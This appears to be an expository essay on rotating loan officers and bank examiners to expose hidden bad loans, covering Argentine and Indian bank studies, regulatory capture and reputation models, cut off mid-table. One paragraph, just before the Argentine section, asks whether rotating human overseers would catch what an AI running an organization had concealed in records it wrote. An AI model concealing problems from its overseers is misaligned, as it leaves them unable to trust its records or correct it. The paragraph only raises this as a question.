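# Rotating Bank Supervisors and Loan Officers to Surface Concealed Problems

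## Why organizations rotate the people who report problems

Job rotation is the practice of moving people from one assignment to another after a set time, regardless of their performance. Prescott and Townsend (2005), in *Private Information and Intertemporal Job Assignments*, cite a survey in which 56% of US establishments with more than 50 employees used it in 1997. Some firms do it to train future managers. Some organizations also rotate people whose work includes reporting on how things are going, such as loan officers, bank supervisors, auditors and diplomats, in the hope that a newcomer will find and report what the last person hid or missed. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, note that US law requires audit firms to rotate the partners who audit listed companies, and that the rating agencies Moody's and S&P began rotating their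 analysts after investors and regulators pressed them over conflicts of interest.

### The officer who grades her own loans

A loan officer at a commercial bank recommends how much to lend to a firm and then reports each month on whether the firm is likely to repay. She reports through an internal risk rating, the bank's own grade of default risk, which might run from 1 for the safest firms to 5 for the riskiest. Suppose a furniture maker she backed two years ago starts losing customers. If she moves its rating from 1 to 3, her superiors learn that the loan has become riskier, but they may also doubt her judgment in recommending it.

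Hertzberg and colleagues model this conflict. An officer is either skilled or unskilled, and the bank initially considers the two equally likely. A skilled officer's loans turn out sound with probability p, an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − p. When a loan has gone bad, a skilled officer notices with probability q and an unskilled one with probability 1 − q. Both p and q are above one half. An officer can prove bad news if she has it, but nobody can prove that she had none, so she can always stay silent. Reporting a bad loan hurts her reputation as a lender but helps her reputation for noticing problems. When p is larger than q, the harm outweighs the benefit, and she has a reason to stay silent.

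These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose p is 0.80, q is 0.75, the borrower's condition stays the same, and the officer cares only about her final reputation. If she reports the bad loan, the bank's estimate of the probability that she is skilled drops from 50% to about 43%. If she says nothing and nobody else will ever look, the estimate stays at about 50%, so she says nothing. Now suppose a successor takes over the borrower, with an even chance of finding the problem and every reason to report it. If the successor reports it, a bank that expects officers to report their own bad loans will conclude that the incumbent both lent badly and failed to notice, and its estimate of her falls to about 8%. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 62%. If she stays silent, the estimate now averages 35%, which is lower than the 43% she gets by reporting,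 so she reports the loan.

The result depends on the numbers. If q is 0.60, staying silent is still the better choice, with or without a successor. Rotation narrows the range of cases in which hiding bad news is advantageous, but does not eliminate it.

### Three ways a change of person can help

In that example the incumbent, the person who now holds the assignment, reports because a successor may expose her. Rotation can also help because the successor sees what the incumbent honestly missed, or because the move ends a relationship that had softened the incumbent's judgment. One reassignment may have all three effects, but each has different requirements, and a policy can meet only some of them.

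The threat of exposure pushes the incumbent to report problems before she moves, but only if she knows that a successor is coming and roughly when. While the move is far off, she may prefer to wait, because the borrower might recover and the problem might never come to light. At the Argentine bank that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, officers' ratings became more accurate as the three-year limit on an assignment drew near. The incumbent also has to care what her employer thinks of her after she has moved on, which is plausible if she stays at the bank and much less so if she is about to retire. Most importantly, the successor must be able to find the problem and prove it.

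A successor's fresh look at old loans can reveal problems even if the incumbent did not fear being found out, and it can catch honest mistakes as well as concealment. The successor needs the skill and time to look, and evidence to examine. At first, she usually has good reason to report problems quickly, because she earns credit for spotting trouble in a loan she did not make, and after some months the borrower's condition becomes her responsibility too. Many banks do something similar on a smaller scale by requiring certain employees to take a long unbroken vacation every year, which, as Prescott and Townsend note, makes a fraud harder to keep going.

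Replacing a loan officer helps only if her relationship with the borrower was making her lenient. An officer who has lunched with a borrower's finance director for three years may give him the benefit of the doubt, and her successor has no such habit. The successor's detachment makes her willing to report problems but gives her no evidence of them. If she must ask the same finance director how the firm is doing, she may be impartial and still misjudge the firm.

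### What a successor can check

Much therefore depends on the kind of information an incumbent leaves behind. A third person can verify hard information, such as a payment record or an account balance, but not soft information, which consists of judgments and impressions. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, illustrate the difference with a borrower's character. A lender can produce records showing that the borrower paid its bills on time, but cannot fully document that the borrower is honest.

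A judgment expressed as a number can still be soft information. An officer's score of 3 for a borrower's honesty is useful to her successor only if both mean the same thing by a 3. Liberti and Petersen therefore treat hard and soft as the ends of a continuum, and an internal risk rating belongs somewhere in the middle. At the Argentine bank, a computer program calculated one rating from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. The officer gave a separate rating that could also reflect her opinion of whether the firm's managers were competent and trustworthy. A successor can recheck the accounts and form her own opinion of the managers, but if that opinion differs from her predecessor's, their superiors can't easily tell who was right or whether the managers have changed.

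Hard information can be manipulated by the people who enter it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined loans that a lender granted on hard information alone, through officers whose incentives rewarded volume. The officers increasingly put applications through the system several times to get them over the cut-off, and the loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. An outsider might have verified every number in those files, but the numbers came from people who wanted the loans approved. Hard information is therefore not always independent, which greatly affects what rotation can achieve. A successor reading the files would need to compare them with evidence that the party under review neither produced nor could alter, such as another bank's record of the same borrower.

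### Examiners and regulatory capture

A bank examiner assesses a whole bank much as a loan officer assesses one borrower. She works for a regulator, and she reads a sample of the bank's loan files, questions managers about the loans that look weak, and checks whether the bank's own risk ratings fit the files. US supervisors summarize the results in a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with ample capital but a growing number of unpaid property loans might get a 2 for capital and a 4 for assets. The examiner has to weigh one against the other, because the overall rating is not a simple average of the parts. Her report combines hard information, such as the unpaid loans, with soft information, such as the quality of management.

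Examiners do not recommend the loans they review, so at first they have less to hide than loan officers do. The longer-term risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator acts in the interest of the industry it regulates instead of the public. An examiner in her sixth year at a bank might accept a manager's explanation for a late-paying borrower that she would have challenged in her first, without having taken a bribe and perhaps without noticing the change. *Big bank regulators at risk of influence?* (2019), an article by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists several sources of the problem. Staff move back and forth between regulators and banks and form connections there. Regulators come to share the industry's outlook through common schooling and experience. An agency funded by bank fees may also feel pressure to attract and keep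 the banks that pay them.

GAO found safeguards at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates the largest US banks, including a rule that lead examiners of large banks move every five years. Such a rule can break personal ties, but it seems a poor remedy for a shared outlook, since the successor probably has the same training and has spent years at similar banks, and it does not change the agency's funding. GAO also found that the agency did not require examiners to record their key discussions with bankers, and that its policy was to delete drafts of its supervisory letters. A new lead examiner could therefore see what her predecessor had finally told the bank, but not necessarily the doubts that were dropped earlier.

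### What rotation costs

The most obvious drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. An officer who has followed a firm for three years knows which excuses are routine and which are new, and much of this is soft information that she could not write down. Liberti and Petersen observe that when bankers change jobs more often, newcomers must rely on the records their predecessors left behind. This is a problem for anyone who rotates staff to uncover concealment, because the newcomer is disinterested but more dependent on the file.

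Rotation also breaks useful relationships. Borrowers tell a familiar officer things that do not appear in the accounts, and they may try harder to repay someone they have dealt with for years than an impersonal institution. The same relationship often makes an officer both better informed and more lenient, so a bank that moves her to reduce the leniency often loses the information too.

A less obvious drawback of rotation is that it blurs responsibility for bad loans. If one officer makes a loan, a second takes over the borrower, and the borrower then defaults, either the first chose badly or the second followed up poorly. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that the bank can tell which happened when hard information shows what each officer did, but not when the information is mostly soft. Because both officers know this, the paper argues, the first takes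 less care over loans that will fall due after she has gone, and the second takes less care in collecting them. On this argument, rotation can make officers careless in a poorly documented business even though it disciplines them in a well-documented one. The paper tests this on crop loans to Indian farmers who kept no accounts.

### Where the idea came from

Economists took up the subject in the 1980s. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied what an employer can learn by comparing people whose individual efforts it cannot see. He showed how team members can hide behind one another, which is the root of the blurred-responsibility problem. He also showed that competition between them is valuable only as a way to extract information. He presents rotation as another way to do this, since it may supply "independent readings of the circumstances in which tasks are being carried out,"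 a phrase that Hertzberg and colleagues quote. The readings need to be independent because a successor who merely repeats the incumbent's reading gives the employer no new information.

Other theorists studied employees who conceal good news. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, asked why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people even though each transfer lost knowledge of the job. Their explanation is the ratchet effect. A worker in a very productive job holds back because an employer who learns how much the job can yield will demand more for the same pay. A worker who will soon leave has no such reason, since the tougher terms will fall on somebody else. Arya and Mittendorf (2004), in *Using Job Rotation to Extract Employee Information*, extended the point to what employees say. Someone about to change tasks can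 speak freely because the employer will use the report mainly to judge the next person.

This reasoning is in tension with the threat of exposure. Arya and Mittendorf's employee is candid because her report will not follow her to the new job, whereas the loan officer is candid because her old loans will. Hertzberg and colleagues acknowledge that rotation cures the ratchet effect only if an employee's career does not depend on how she seems to have performed in past assignments. An organization that rotates people should at least know which motive it is relying on, because promising a clean slate weakens the fear of exposure, while judging people on past assignments makes them less free to speak.

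The sociologist Max Weber had considered rotation much earlier, as a way for rulers to control distant officials. Weber's *The Religion of China* (1951 in English translation) says that the empire moved officials after terms of formally three years and barred them from serving in their home provinces. Brown and Xie (2015), in *Between heaven and earth*, trace both practices to the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), whose court wanted to insulate its administrators from local influence. They dispute much of Weber's picture of the Chinese state, particularly his view that officials answered only to their superiors. In Weber's account, the transfers stopped officials from building independent power but did not help the court learn what was happening in the provinces. A new official often could not understand the local dialect and did not know the local law. He depended on an interpreter, a native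 adviser and long-serving subordinates, and real power passed to them. Unless the emperor was unusually energetic, officials typically understated the taxable land and the number of taxpayers by about 40%.

In an AI-run organization, where AI systems do most of the work, make most of the decisions and write most of the records under human oversight, each new overseer could be in much the same position as that official. If every successor reads records the AI wrote, would rotating them still uncover what the AI had concealed?

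## An Argentine bank that reassigned borrowers every three years

The most detailed evidence that rotation brings hidden problems to light comes from the Argentine business of a large multinational bank, where a loan officer could expect to give up each borrower after about three years. Using the bank's internal records, Hertzberg and colleagues found that officers who expected to be rotated reported more accurately and reported more bad news, and that the bank's lending responded more to their reports. Admitting a problem also hurt an officer's career less than having a successor expose it. These main findings appear in the abstract of the final article, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The figures given here for the bank come from the full public draft of April 2008.

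### The bank and its rule

The records run from December 1997 to December 2004 and cover 1,248 small and medium-sized firms, 100 loan officers and 4,191 relationships, each defined as one officer's time with one firm. (A table in the same draft gives 4,181.) The median officer handled ten firms. On the five-point rating scale, the bank required a 4 or a 5 for any firm in default or foreclosure, so officers could choose only among 1, 2 and 3 for the rest. Most firms were rated 1. Over the whole sample, 10% of the firms rated 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37% of those rated 2 and 49% of those rated 3, so on average the ratings helped predict default.

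The loan officer's contract gave her no direct reason to rate firms honestly, because her pay didn't depend on whether her ratings turned out to be right. She earned a fixed wage and a year-end bonus that the bank set at its discretion. The bonus tended to rise with the revenue from her firms, which rewarded her for lending.

The bank's credit policy, which applied in every country where it operated, recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. Managers followed it loosely. During the first two and a half years, the monthly chance that a borrower would move to another officer stayed below 5%. Of the relationships that reached month 34, 58% ended within the next three months. For the rest, the monthly chance of a move then fell by about half. An officer could therefore foresee that she would probably lose the borrower in months 34 to 36.

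### Separating the officer from the borrower

Most reassignments at the bank can't be used to judge how rotation affects reporting. When a firm fell more than 30 days behind on its interest, the bank often passed it to a restructuring specialist. In those cases bad news caused the change of officer, so a researcher who compared firms before and after every change would get cause and effect backwards.

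Reassignments under the three-year rule are different because their timing depends only on when the officer took on the firm. An officer with ten firms had usually taken them on at different times. In the same month, she might be 20 months into one relationship and 33 months into another, with the same workload, habits and national economy. If she rated the second firm more candidly, the approaching reassignment window was a likely reason.

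Another possibility is that borrowers themselves change around the three-year mark. To test this, Hertzberg and colleagues used a registry in which Argentina's central bank collects every lender's monthly rating of every borrower. The median firm in the sample borrowed from seven banks and owed this one only 17% of its bank debt. If such a firm starts losing customers, all seven lenders can react. The researchers therefore asked whether the officer's rating helped predict default over the next twelve months after controlling for the other banks' ratings of the same firm in the same month, differences between officers, and shocks to each industry in each month.

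### Ratings that faded and recovered

Toward the end of the first year of a relationship, a firm rated 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than a firm rated 1, after controlling for other banks' ratings. By months 22 to 24 the difference had disappeared, so the officer's choice between a 1 and a 2 added no information beyond the other lenders' ratings. Most of the lost predictive power had returned by months 28 to 30, and in the rotation window the gap between a 1 and a 2 was 28 percentage points. The individual quarterly estimates are imprecise, but both the decline and the recovery are too large to attribute to chance.

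The errors also favored borrowers. The bank's average rating became steadily more favorable than the other banks' ratings would justify, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation in months 19 to 21, and nearly all of that leniency had gone by months 31 to 33. Officers were rating weak firms as safe, then downgrading them as reassignment approached. Carelessness alone would have left the average about where it was, because officers would have rated some sound firms too harshly and some weak firms too kindly.

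The prospect of a move changed the officers' behavior, even when no new officer arrived. An incumbent could have an honest reason to lower a rating before a handover, because a new officer may cut or mishandle the firm's credit. Hertzberg and colleagues tested this explanation on the relationships that passed through the window without a change of officer, and found that ratings fell and recovered in much the same way. The estimates for this smaller group are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference from the others. The comparison is more credible because neither the firm's rating nor the officer's record of downgrades six months earlier predicted which relationships the bank would end.

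Learning does not easily explain the pattern either. An officer who gradually learns about a firm should rate it more accurately each year, but these officers rated firms less accurately in the second year than in the first.

### The computer's ratings as a placebo

A computer program separately rated firms in 30 categories, leaving the officer no room for opinion. If firms simply became easier to predict as the three-year mark approached, the computer's ratings should have improved along with the officer's. The officer's ratings had become less predictive and then recovered, but when Hertzberg and colleagues ran the same analysis on the computer's ratings, they found no pattern in predictive power around the window.

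The researchers also infer that the officer knew about the trouble and kept it to herself. She had to gather fresh figures from the firm each month for the program, which meant regular contact with it. The program's ratings were no worse in the second year than in the third, so she was evidently still collecting the figures. This inference is plausible but less secure than the rest of the argument. An officer can forward a firm's accounts every month without thinking hard about whether its managers are competent, and a coming handover might make her think harder. The steady leniency of her second-year ratings counts against that explanation but does not rule it out.

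Several other checks supported the result. When the researchers applied the rule at two years instead of three, they found no temporary recovery at the false date. Other banks' ratings of the firms and lending to them did not shift near the real window, and neither did the firms' default rate. The result did not change when the researchers controlled for each officer's circumstances in each month, including how many firms she had just gained or lost.

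### What the bank did with the better ratings

More informative ratings would have changed little if superiors had already been hearing the same bad news informally. The researchers therefore looked at how much the bank lent to each firm, adjusting for what the firm borrowed elsewhere. In the year before the window, a worse rating went with a clear reduction in lending, which had not reliably been the case earlier. They calculate that a firm downgraded by the average amount in that year would have lost between 5% and 9% of its credit from the bank.

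Average lending nevertheless rose by about half between roughly months 20 and 29. (The draft gives 41%, which is the difference in logarithms read as a percentage.) Hertzberg and colleagues explain the rise by saying that once officers identify the weak firms, the bank can lend more confidently to the rest. Economic theory supports this, but the timing fits only loosely. Lending was already growing in months 22 to 24, when the ratings had no predictive power of their own, and it was also most sensitive to ratings in those months. Lending had fallen somewhat by the window itself. The evidence that rotation changed what officers reported is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improved how the bank allocated credit.

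### Why an officer waits until the third year

The main parameters in the study's model are p, the chance that a skilled officer's loan is sound, and q, the chance that a skilled officer notices a bad one. A borrower's prospects can also change for reasons unrelated to the officer, which explains the delay. A sound firm may lose its largest customer, or a weak one may win a contract that rescues it.

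In the model, the officer makes the loan in an initial period and keeps the borrower through a middle period, and the borrower's prospects may reverse between the two. In the last period, either the officer continues or a successor takes over, and the borrower's prospects no longer change. The officer's reputation, which is the bank's estimate of the probability that she is skilled, again starts at 0.50.

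This example is constructed from the model and is not in the draft. It sets p to 0.8, q to 0.65 and the chance of a reversal to 0.2. A skilled officer's borrower is in trouble in the middle period if the loan was bad from the start and stayed bad (probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) or was sound and turned bad (probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), for a total probability of 0.32. For an unskilled officer, the total is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

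An officer who notices trouble with a loan can report it or hide it, and the bank will revise its estimate of her skill accordingly. A skilled officer notices a bad loan with probability 0.65 and an unskilled one with probability 0.35. Her successor is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, so the chance that the successor finds the trouble is the average of the two, 0.5. For now, the table covers the case where the bank expects officers to hide bad news and therefore learns nothing from the incumbent's silence alone.

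| What the bank sees | Probability if she is skilled | Probability if she is unskilled | Her reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reports the trouble | 0.32 × 0.65 = 0.208 | 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.238 | 0.208 / 0.446 = 0.47 |
| She hides it and there is no successor | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| She hides it and a successor reports it | 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 | 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.32 |
| She hides it and a successor finds nothing | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 | 0.84 / 1.50 = 0.56 |

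Without rotation, she gets 0.47 from reporting the trouble and 0.50 from hiding it, so she hides it. With rotation, she knows that the borrower is in difficulty and that her successor has an even chance of finding out. Hiding then gives her 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.44 on average, less than the 0.47 from reporting, so she reports.

If officers report problems, the bank will soon stop expecting them to hide any. This strengthens the incentive to report, because an incumbent's reputation now falls to 0.20 if she is caught hiding a problem. Her average reputation from hiding drops to 0.39, while reporting still gives her 0.47.

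With the same numbers, she does better by not speaking up earlier, because delay gives the borrower a chance to recover and makes her own part in the failure harder to establish. If she reports a bad loan in the initial period, nobody can blame events, because the borrower's prospects have not yet had time to change, and her reputation falls to 0.13 / 0.41, or 0.32. If she waits, the borrower recovers with probability 0.2, neither she nor her successor has anything to report, and her reputation ends at 0.58. With probability 0.8 the trouble persists, and she reports it in the middle period and ends at 0.47. Her expected reputation if she waits is therefore about 0.49, compared with 0.32 if she reports immediately.

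In the draft, an officer who faces no successor hides bad news exactly when q is below p − c(2p − 1), where c is the chance of a reversal. Here that threshold is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. A successor lowers it to about 0.63. Between roughly 0.60 and 0.63, the outcome depends on what the bank expects, since either hiding or reporting can sustain itself. Below 0.60, she hides the trouble whether or not a successor is coming. The thresholds assume a successor who finds the trouble half the time, and one who finds it less often would deter less.

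### What candor and exposure cost

The model is useful only if bad news hurts officers' careers, and hurts them more when someone else reports it. Hertzberg and colleagues could not see what officers earned, so they judged the bank's opinion of each officer by the number of firms it assigned to her and the total lending to those firms, reasoning that a bank gives more business to people it trusts. All but one of the officers still worked at the bank at the end of the seven years, which made their careers easy to follow.

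An officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before the window later had about 13.5% fewer firms (a drop of 0.145 in logarithms). For someone with ten firms, that means losing one or two. Downgrading a firm seven to twelve months before the window reduced the number by about 8%. A newly arrived officer who downgraded a firm within six months of the window had no measurable loss, as the model predicts for someone who did not make the loan.

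When the downgrade came after the window instead, the firm's previous officer had about 28% fewer firms and roughly half as much lending afterward. In the draft's introduction, the penalty for being exposed is two to four times the penalty for reporting the problem oneself. A later passage says four to five times, but that range matches only the estimates that omit the quality of an officer's other firms and the number of windows she had passed without incident. With those included, the ratio is 2.3 for the number of firms and 3.7 for the amount of lending.

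These ratios depend on a small number of events. Officers made about ten times as many downgrades in the six months before the window as in the six months after it. This is what one would expect if the threat was working, but it leaves few exposures to study. The researchers also dated the downgrades by the window rather than by the actual handover, so some of the "exposures" may be late reports by an incumbent who had stayed on. The ordering of the costs seems more reliable than their exact size.

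The career evidence helps rule out other explanations of why officers kept quiet. If an officer had been colluding with a borrower, downgrading the firm in the middle of the relationship would have been a sign of honesty and should have helped her career, but it hurt it. If the bank were punishing inaccurate ratings, an officer should also have lost business when her successor raised a firm's rating, but the researchers found no such effect. The bank seems to have held bad loans against the officers who made them, which is a reasonable way to judge lenders but is also why they hid the loans.

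The same tension appears outside lending. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2020) followed the careers of analysts at Moody's. Accurate analysts were more likely to be promoted, but analysts who downgraded firms more often were less likely to be. An employer can value accuracy and still penalize employees who deliver bad news.

### How far the result travels

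Officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as the window approached. Downgrades by these officers or their successors also had no significant effect on how much business the bank later gave them. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that the bank had already formed its opinion of senior officers, so it learned little from one more bad loan. The comparison involves only about 25 officers, and the bank did not assign firms to older and younger officers at random. Still, the finding fits the rest of the argument. It also poses a problem for anyone designing a rotation policy, because senior staff often handle an organization's most important relationships and the threat of exposure may influence them least.

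The study covers one bank over a short period. Its records begin in December 1997, so no relationship reached the three-year window before late 2000. The comparison with other banks ends in December 2001, because the central bank closed the registry to the public the following month. All the expected moves in the analysis therefore fall within little more than a year, while Argentina was heading toward default on its government debt. Comparing firms in the same industry and the same month removes much of the crisis's influence, but it doesn't show whether officers would have reacted as strongly in calmer times, when fewer of their firms were close to failing and waiting for a recovery was more likely to work.

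Research on corporate credit ratings provides some support. Dinkelaker, Mattig and Morkoetter examined the long-term ratings of S&P 500 companies between 2002 and 2015 in *A Closer Look at Credit Rating Processes*. After a new analyst took over a company, rating changes became more frequent and downgrades more likely. This is consistent with newcomers finding, or being willing to report, problems that their predecessors had not. However, it concerns what happens after a handover, whereas the main finding in Argentina was that incumbents changed their ratings beforehand.

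The study also does not identify the best interval between moves. Nearly all the officers worked under the same three-year recommendation, so it cannot show what they would do under a two-year rule, a five-year rule or none. In the model, the bank should rotate officers as often as possible, but only because the model leaves out all the drawbacks of rotation.

The bank tolerated unreliable ratings for a long stretch of each relationship. A firm that ran into trouble in month 15 might keep its good rating for a year or more before the officer reported the problem, time in which the bank could have called in collateral or stopped lending. Hertzberg and colleagues infer that more frequent rotation must be costly, or the bank would have adopted it. This assumes the bank chose the interval carefully, but the three-year limit was a worldwide recommendation, and nothing in the study indicates that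 anyone had weighed the costs and benefits for small business loans in Argentina.

More recent evidence suggests that such costs are real. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) used monthly employment records from Brazil for 2003 to 2019. Banks with higher staff turnover had thinner buffers against losses and lower profits, and the effects were stronger when the turnover was among loan officers. Turnover is more disruptive than rotation, since someone who leaves the bank can no longer answer a successor's questions. A rotated officer may still be nearby, as at the Argentine bank, where the whole division worked in one building.

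Hertzberg and colleagues propose that a bank could keep the benefit of rotation with fewer of its drawbacks by moving only some officers, at random, so that all of them remain uncertain. The proposal is sensible, since officers became more candid even in relationships that outlasted the window, but the study did not test it. Its officers faced a high chance of a move in a period they could foresee. A small chance of a move every month might keep officers honest in their ratings throughout a relationship, or it might be too small to influence anyone.

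The threat also depended on the evidence available to a successor. Bhowal and colleagues, who studied Indian crop loans that gave a newcomer very little to check, point out that the Argentine loans came with documents and with interest payments due before the loan matured. A newcomer could see whether a firm had paid on time, compare its accounts with what her predecessor had written about it, and visit the firm. Until January 2002 she could also look up how other banks rated it, with a delay of about four months. The incumbent had written only her own ratings and comments, and she could not keep a missed payment out of the bank's records. The study does not establish which of these sources successors relied on, or how candid incumbents would have been without them.

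## Indian crop loans where a successor could not check the work

A public-sector bank in India moved its rural loan officers after about three years, much as the Argentine bank did, but the loans they made shortly before moving turned out worse. Bhowal and colleagues examined 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 branches, using records from October 2005 to May 2012. The Indian officers seem to have become less careful as a move approached, unlike the Argentine officers, who became more candid. The most likely reason is that an Indian successor had almost nothing to check.

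### Lending without paperwork

The loan officer was the branch manager, who met every borrower in person and could approve these loans without asking anyone more senior. Half the loans were for 30,000 rupees (about $450) or less. The farmers worked less than two hectares, kept no financial records and had no checking or savings account at the bank. They filed no tax returns, because India does not tax farm income. The only hard information about a farmer was whether he had repaid earlier loans from the same bank.

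The rest depended on the officer's judgment. Two farmers may both have clean repayment records, yet one has relatives who will help after a bad harvest and the other plans to spend the money on a family ceremony. An officer who knows the village can tell them apart but can't prove it to anyone else. She also needs this knowledge when a farmer misses a payment, because more time may help him repay if his crop failed, but not if he could pay and chooses not to.

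Each loan ran for exactly 12 months, with the full amount and interest due at the end. On the due date, 63% of the loans had not been repaid in full and were in default, but only 27% stayed unpaid long enough to count as nonperforming, which for a rice farmer meant more than a year. Officers had little leverage because politicians of every party tended to intervene when a bank tried to seize a farmer's land or crop. Officers could threaten to refuse the next loan or use their local contacts to press for repayment.

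### Why both officers can neglect the same loan

An officer's scheduled move came between her 33rd and 39th months at a branch, depending on when a replacement was ready. A loan she approved in month 20 fell due in month 32, while she was still there, but one from month 30 fell due in month 42, after she had left. So when she approved a loan, she knew fairly well whether she would have to collect it.

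In annual appraisals, the bank counted loan performance only when it could attribute the result to the employee. A default on a loan that two officers had handled could be either one's fault, so it had little effect on either record.

A made-up example shows how splitting the work and credit for a loan can reduce effort. Suppose that choosing a borrower carefully takes an officer 3 units of effort, following up carefully takes another 3, and each raises the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. A repaid loan earns 20 units of credit with the bank. An officer who handles the loan alone gains an average of 4 units from each task for 3 units of effort, so she does both carefully. If two officers split the tasks and share the credit equally, each gains an average of only 2 units for the same effort. Neither officer then does her task carefully, and the chance of repayment is 40 percentage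 points lower.

Holding both officers fully responsible, a remedy that Holmstrom considered for teams in general, would be hard to do fairly here. Nearly two loans in three missed their due date, so a careful officer would often be blamed for the weather, local politics or her colleague's work.

### Defaults as a move approached

Bhowal and colleagues compared loans made before and after each month of an officer's tenure, controlling for differences between farmers, officers and seasons. They found no clear difference until month 27, but from then on the gap widened every month. Any loan made after month 27 would come due after the officer had left, even if the officer stayed the full 39 months.

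They also took 36 months as the expected tenure and looked at loans made near its end. Loans that officers made in the last six, three and one months were 10, 18 and 22 percentage points more likely to default, which are increases of about 16%, 28% and 34% relative to the average default rate of 63%. The paper prints the point figures as percentages, but they are percentage points because they come from regressions in which a loan counts as 1 if it defaults and 0 if it does not. When the researchers also controlled for fixed differences between farmers, the figures were 11, 14 and 32 points.

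These estimates probably understate how much worse a loan did if it changed hands, because the six-month comparison counts loans from months 28 to 30 among the earlier, unaffected loans, even though most of them changed hands too. When the researchers compared loans that passed from one officer to another with those that did not, the gap was 42 to 48 points.

That larger figure may instead be too high. An unpaid loan stays open longer, giving it more time to pass to a new officer. If the data include handovers after the due date, some defaults caused the change of officer rather than resulting from it. The estimates based on expected tenure avoid this problem because they depend only on when the officer made the loan.

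### Careful about what a successor could prove

Officers who were about to move did take care over borrowers' repayment history, which their successors could check. Among 14,239 loans to returning borrowers, those to farmers who had defaulted on their previous loan were 3 to 5 percentage points less likely than the others to have been made in an officer's last six months. The number and value of loans, which anyone could also look up, did not change noticeably.

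The effect on past defaulters is small, but it is the most telling result in the study. The late loans went to farmers with somewhat better repayment records, and those farmers still defaulted more often. A successor who read the files would have found nothing wrong with her predecessor's choice of borrowers. During those months, the officers seem to have been careless only about what she could not prove.

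Successors apparently suspected this. Farmers who had repaid a loan that passed from one officer to another waited 33 to 40 days longer for a new loan than other farmers did. They were also less likely to get one within six months, by 12 to 17 percentage points according to the paper's text but 4 to 15 according to its table. Bhowal and colleagues infer that new officers distrusted the borrowers their predecessors had taken on late in their postings. A new officer had no evidence to show her superiors, but she could refuse to lend, which hurt farmers who had repaid their loans.

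### Was it really neglect?

The defaults could have other causes. An outgoing officer might have been hiding bad debts by issuing new loans so that borrowers could repay old ones. If her successor refused to continue, defaults would rise because rotation had exposed the problem, as intended. A successor might also lack local knowledge, or farmers might feel less obliged to repay a stranger.

Delayed departures help separate neglect from these other possibilities. Suppose an officer makes a loan in month 26 and expects to leave in month 36, but stays until month 39 because no replacement is ready. She collects the loan herself in month 38, so no successor has refused a rollover, had to learn the district or disrupted a relationship. Loans of this kind still defaulted about 15 percentage points more often than loans the officer had always expected to collect. Officers seem to have taken less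 care with these loans because they expected to leave before collecting them.

This is the study's best evidence of neglect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test uses loans from about months 25 to 27, when the month-by-month comparison found little or no deterioration. A likely reason is that the test adjusts for default falling as an officer gains experience, so it measures a departure from an improving trend. The researchers report that their results hold without that adjustment.

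Other checks address the rival explanations one at a time:

- **Rollovers.** Loans that changed hands also defaulted more often among farmers who had borrowed only once from the outgoing officer, so she had no earlier loan of her own to disguise.
- **Inexperience.** In the weeks around a handover, the outgoing officer's last loans defaulted 35 to 43 points more often than her successor's first ones. If inexperience were the main problem, the newcomer's loans should have been worse.
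- **Broken relationships.** Late loans did worse even when the farmer's previous loan had come from a different officer. In the six-month comparison, though, the increase was about 7 points for these farmers and 13 for those who had borrowed from the same officer before, so lost relationships may have played some part.

The bank also transferred some officers early, for administrative reasons that the researchers could not fully observe. These officers had less time to plan, and the loans they handed over defaulted less often than those handed over by officers who left on schedule, which is consistent with planned neglect. But even among the loans of officers who left early, the default rate was 33 to 41 percentage points higher for loans that changed hands than for those that did not, a gap not much smaller than in the main sample. Much of the gap may therefore come from what happened after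 the handover, or from how handovers are counted in the data.

Bhowal and colleagues suspect that successors neglected the loans they inherited, but call their evidence suggestive. Almost all loans made in the last months of an officer's tenure were sure to pass to a successor. Among these, the later a loan was made, the more time it spent under the successor and the more likely it was to default. The same pattern could have appeared if successors tried hard but knew nobody in the village. The study's evidence that outgoing officers took less care is good, but its evidence that incoming officers also did so is much weaker.

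### What borrowers lose when an officer leaves

Losing a familiar officer can harm borrowers even if everyone does their job. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, followed 187,000 clients of the microcredit division of BancoEstado, Chile's largest lender to small businesses, from 2006 to 2008. The bank assigned new clients to whichever officer at the branch was free, and its loans had little real collateral. A central department set each client's risk category from hard information, but the officer estimated how much the client could afford to repay, often from figures with no formal record.

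While an officer was absent or after she had left, her clients' monthly chance of getting a new loan fell by 1.18 percentage points from the usual 6% or so, a drop of one fifth. The bank approved fewer applications, and the clients also applied less often. Among clients who had been up to date, the chance of missing a payment rose by 0.87 percentage points from the usual 4% or so.

Drexler and Schoar separated the absences by cause because an officer who falls seriously ill has no time to brief a replacement, and a fired officer has no reason to. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

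| Why the officer was away | Monthly chance of a new loan (norm 6.0%) | Chance of a loan from another bank (norm 16.9%) | Chance of a first missed payment (norm 4.0%) | Default by clients already over 60 days late (norm 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | −1.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 | no clear change |
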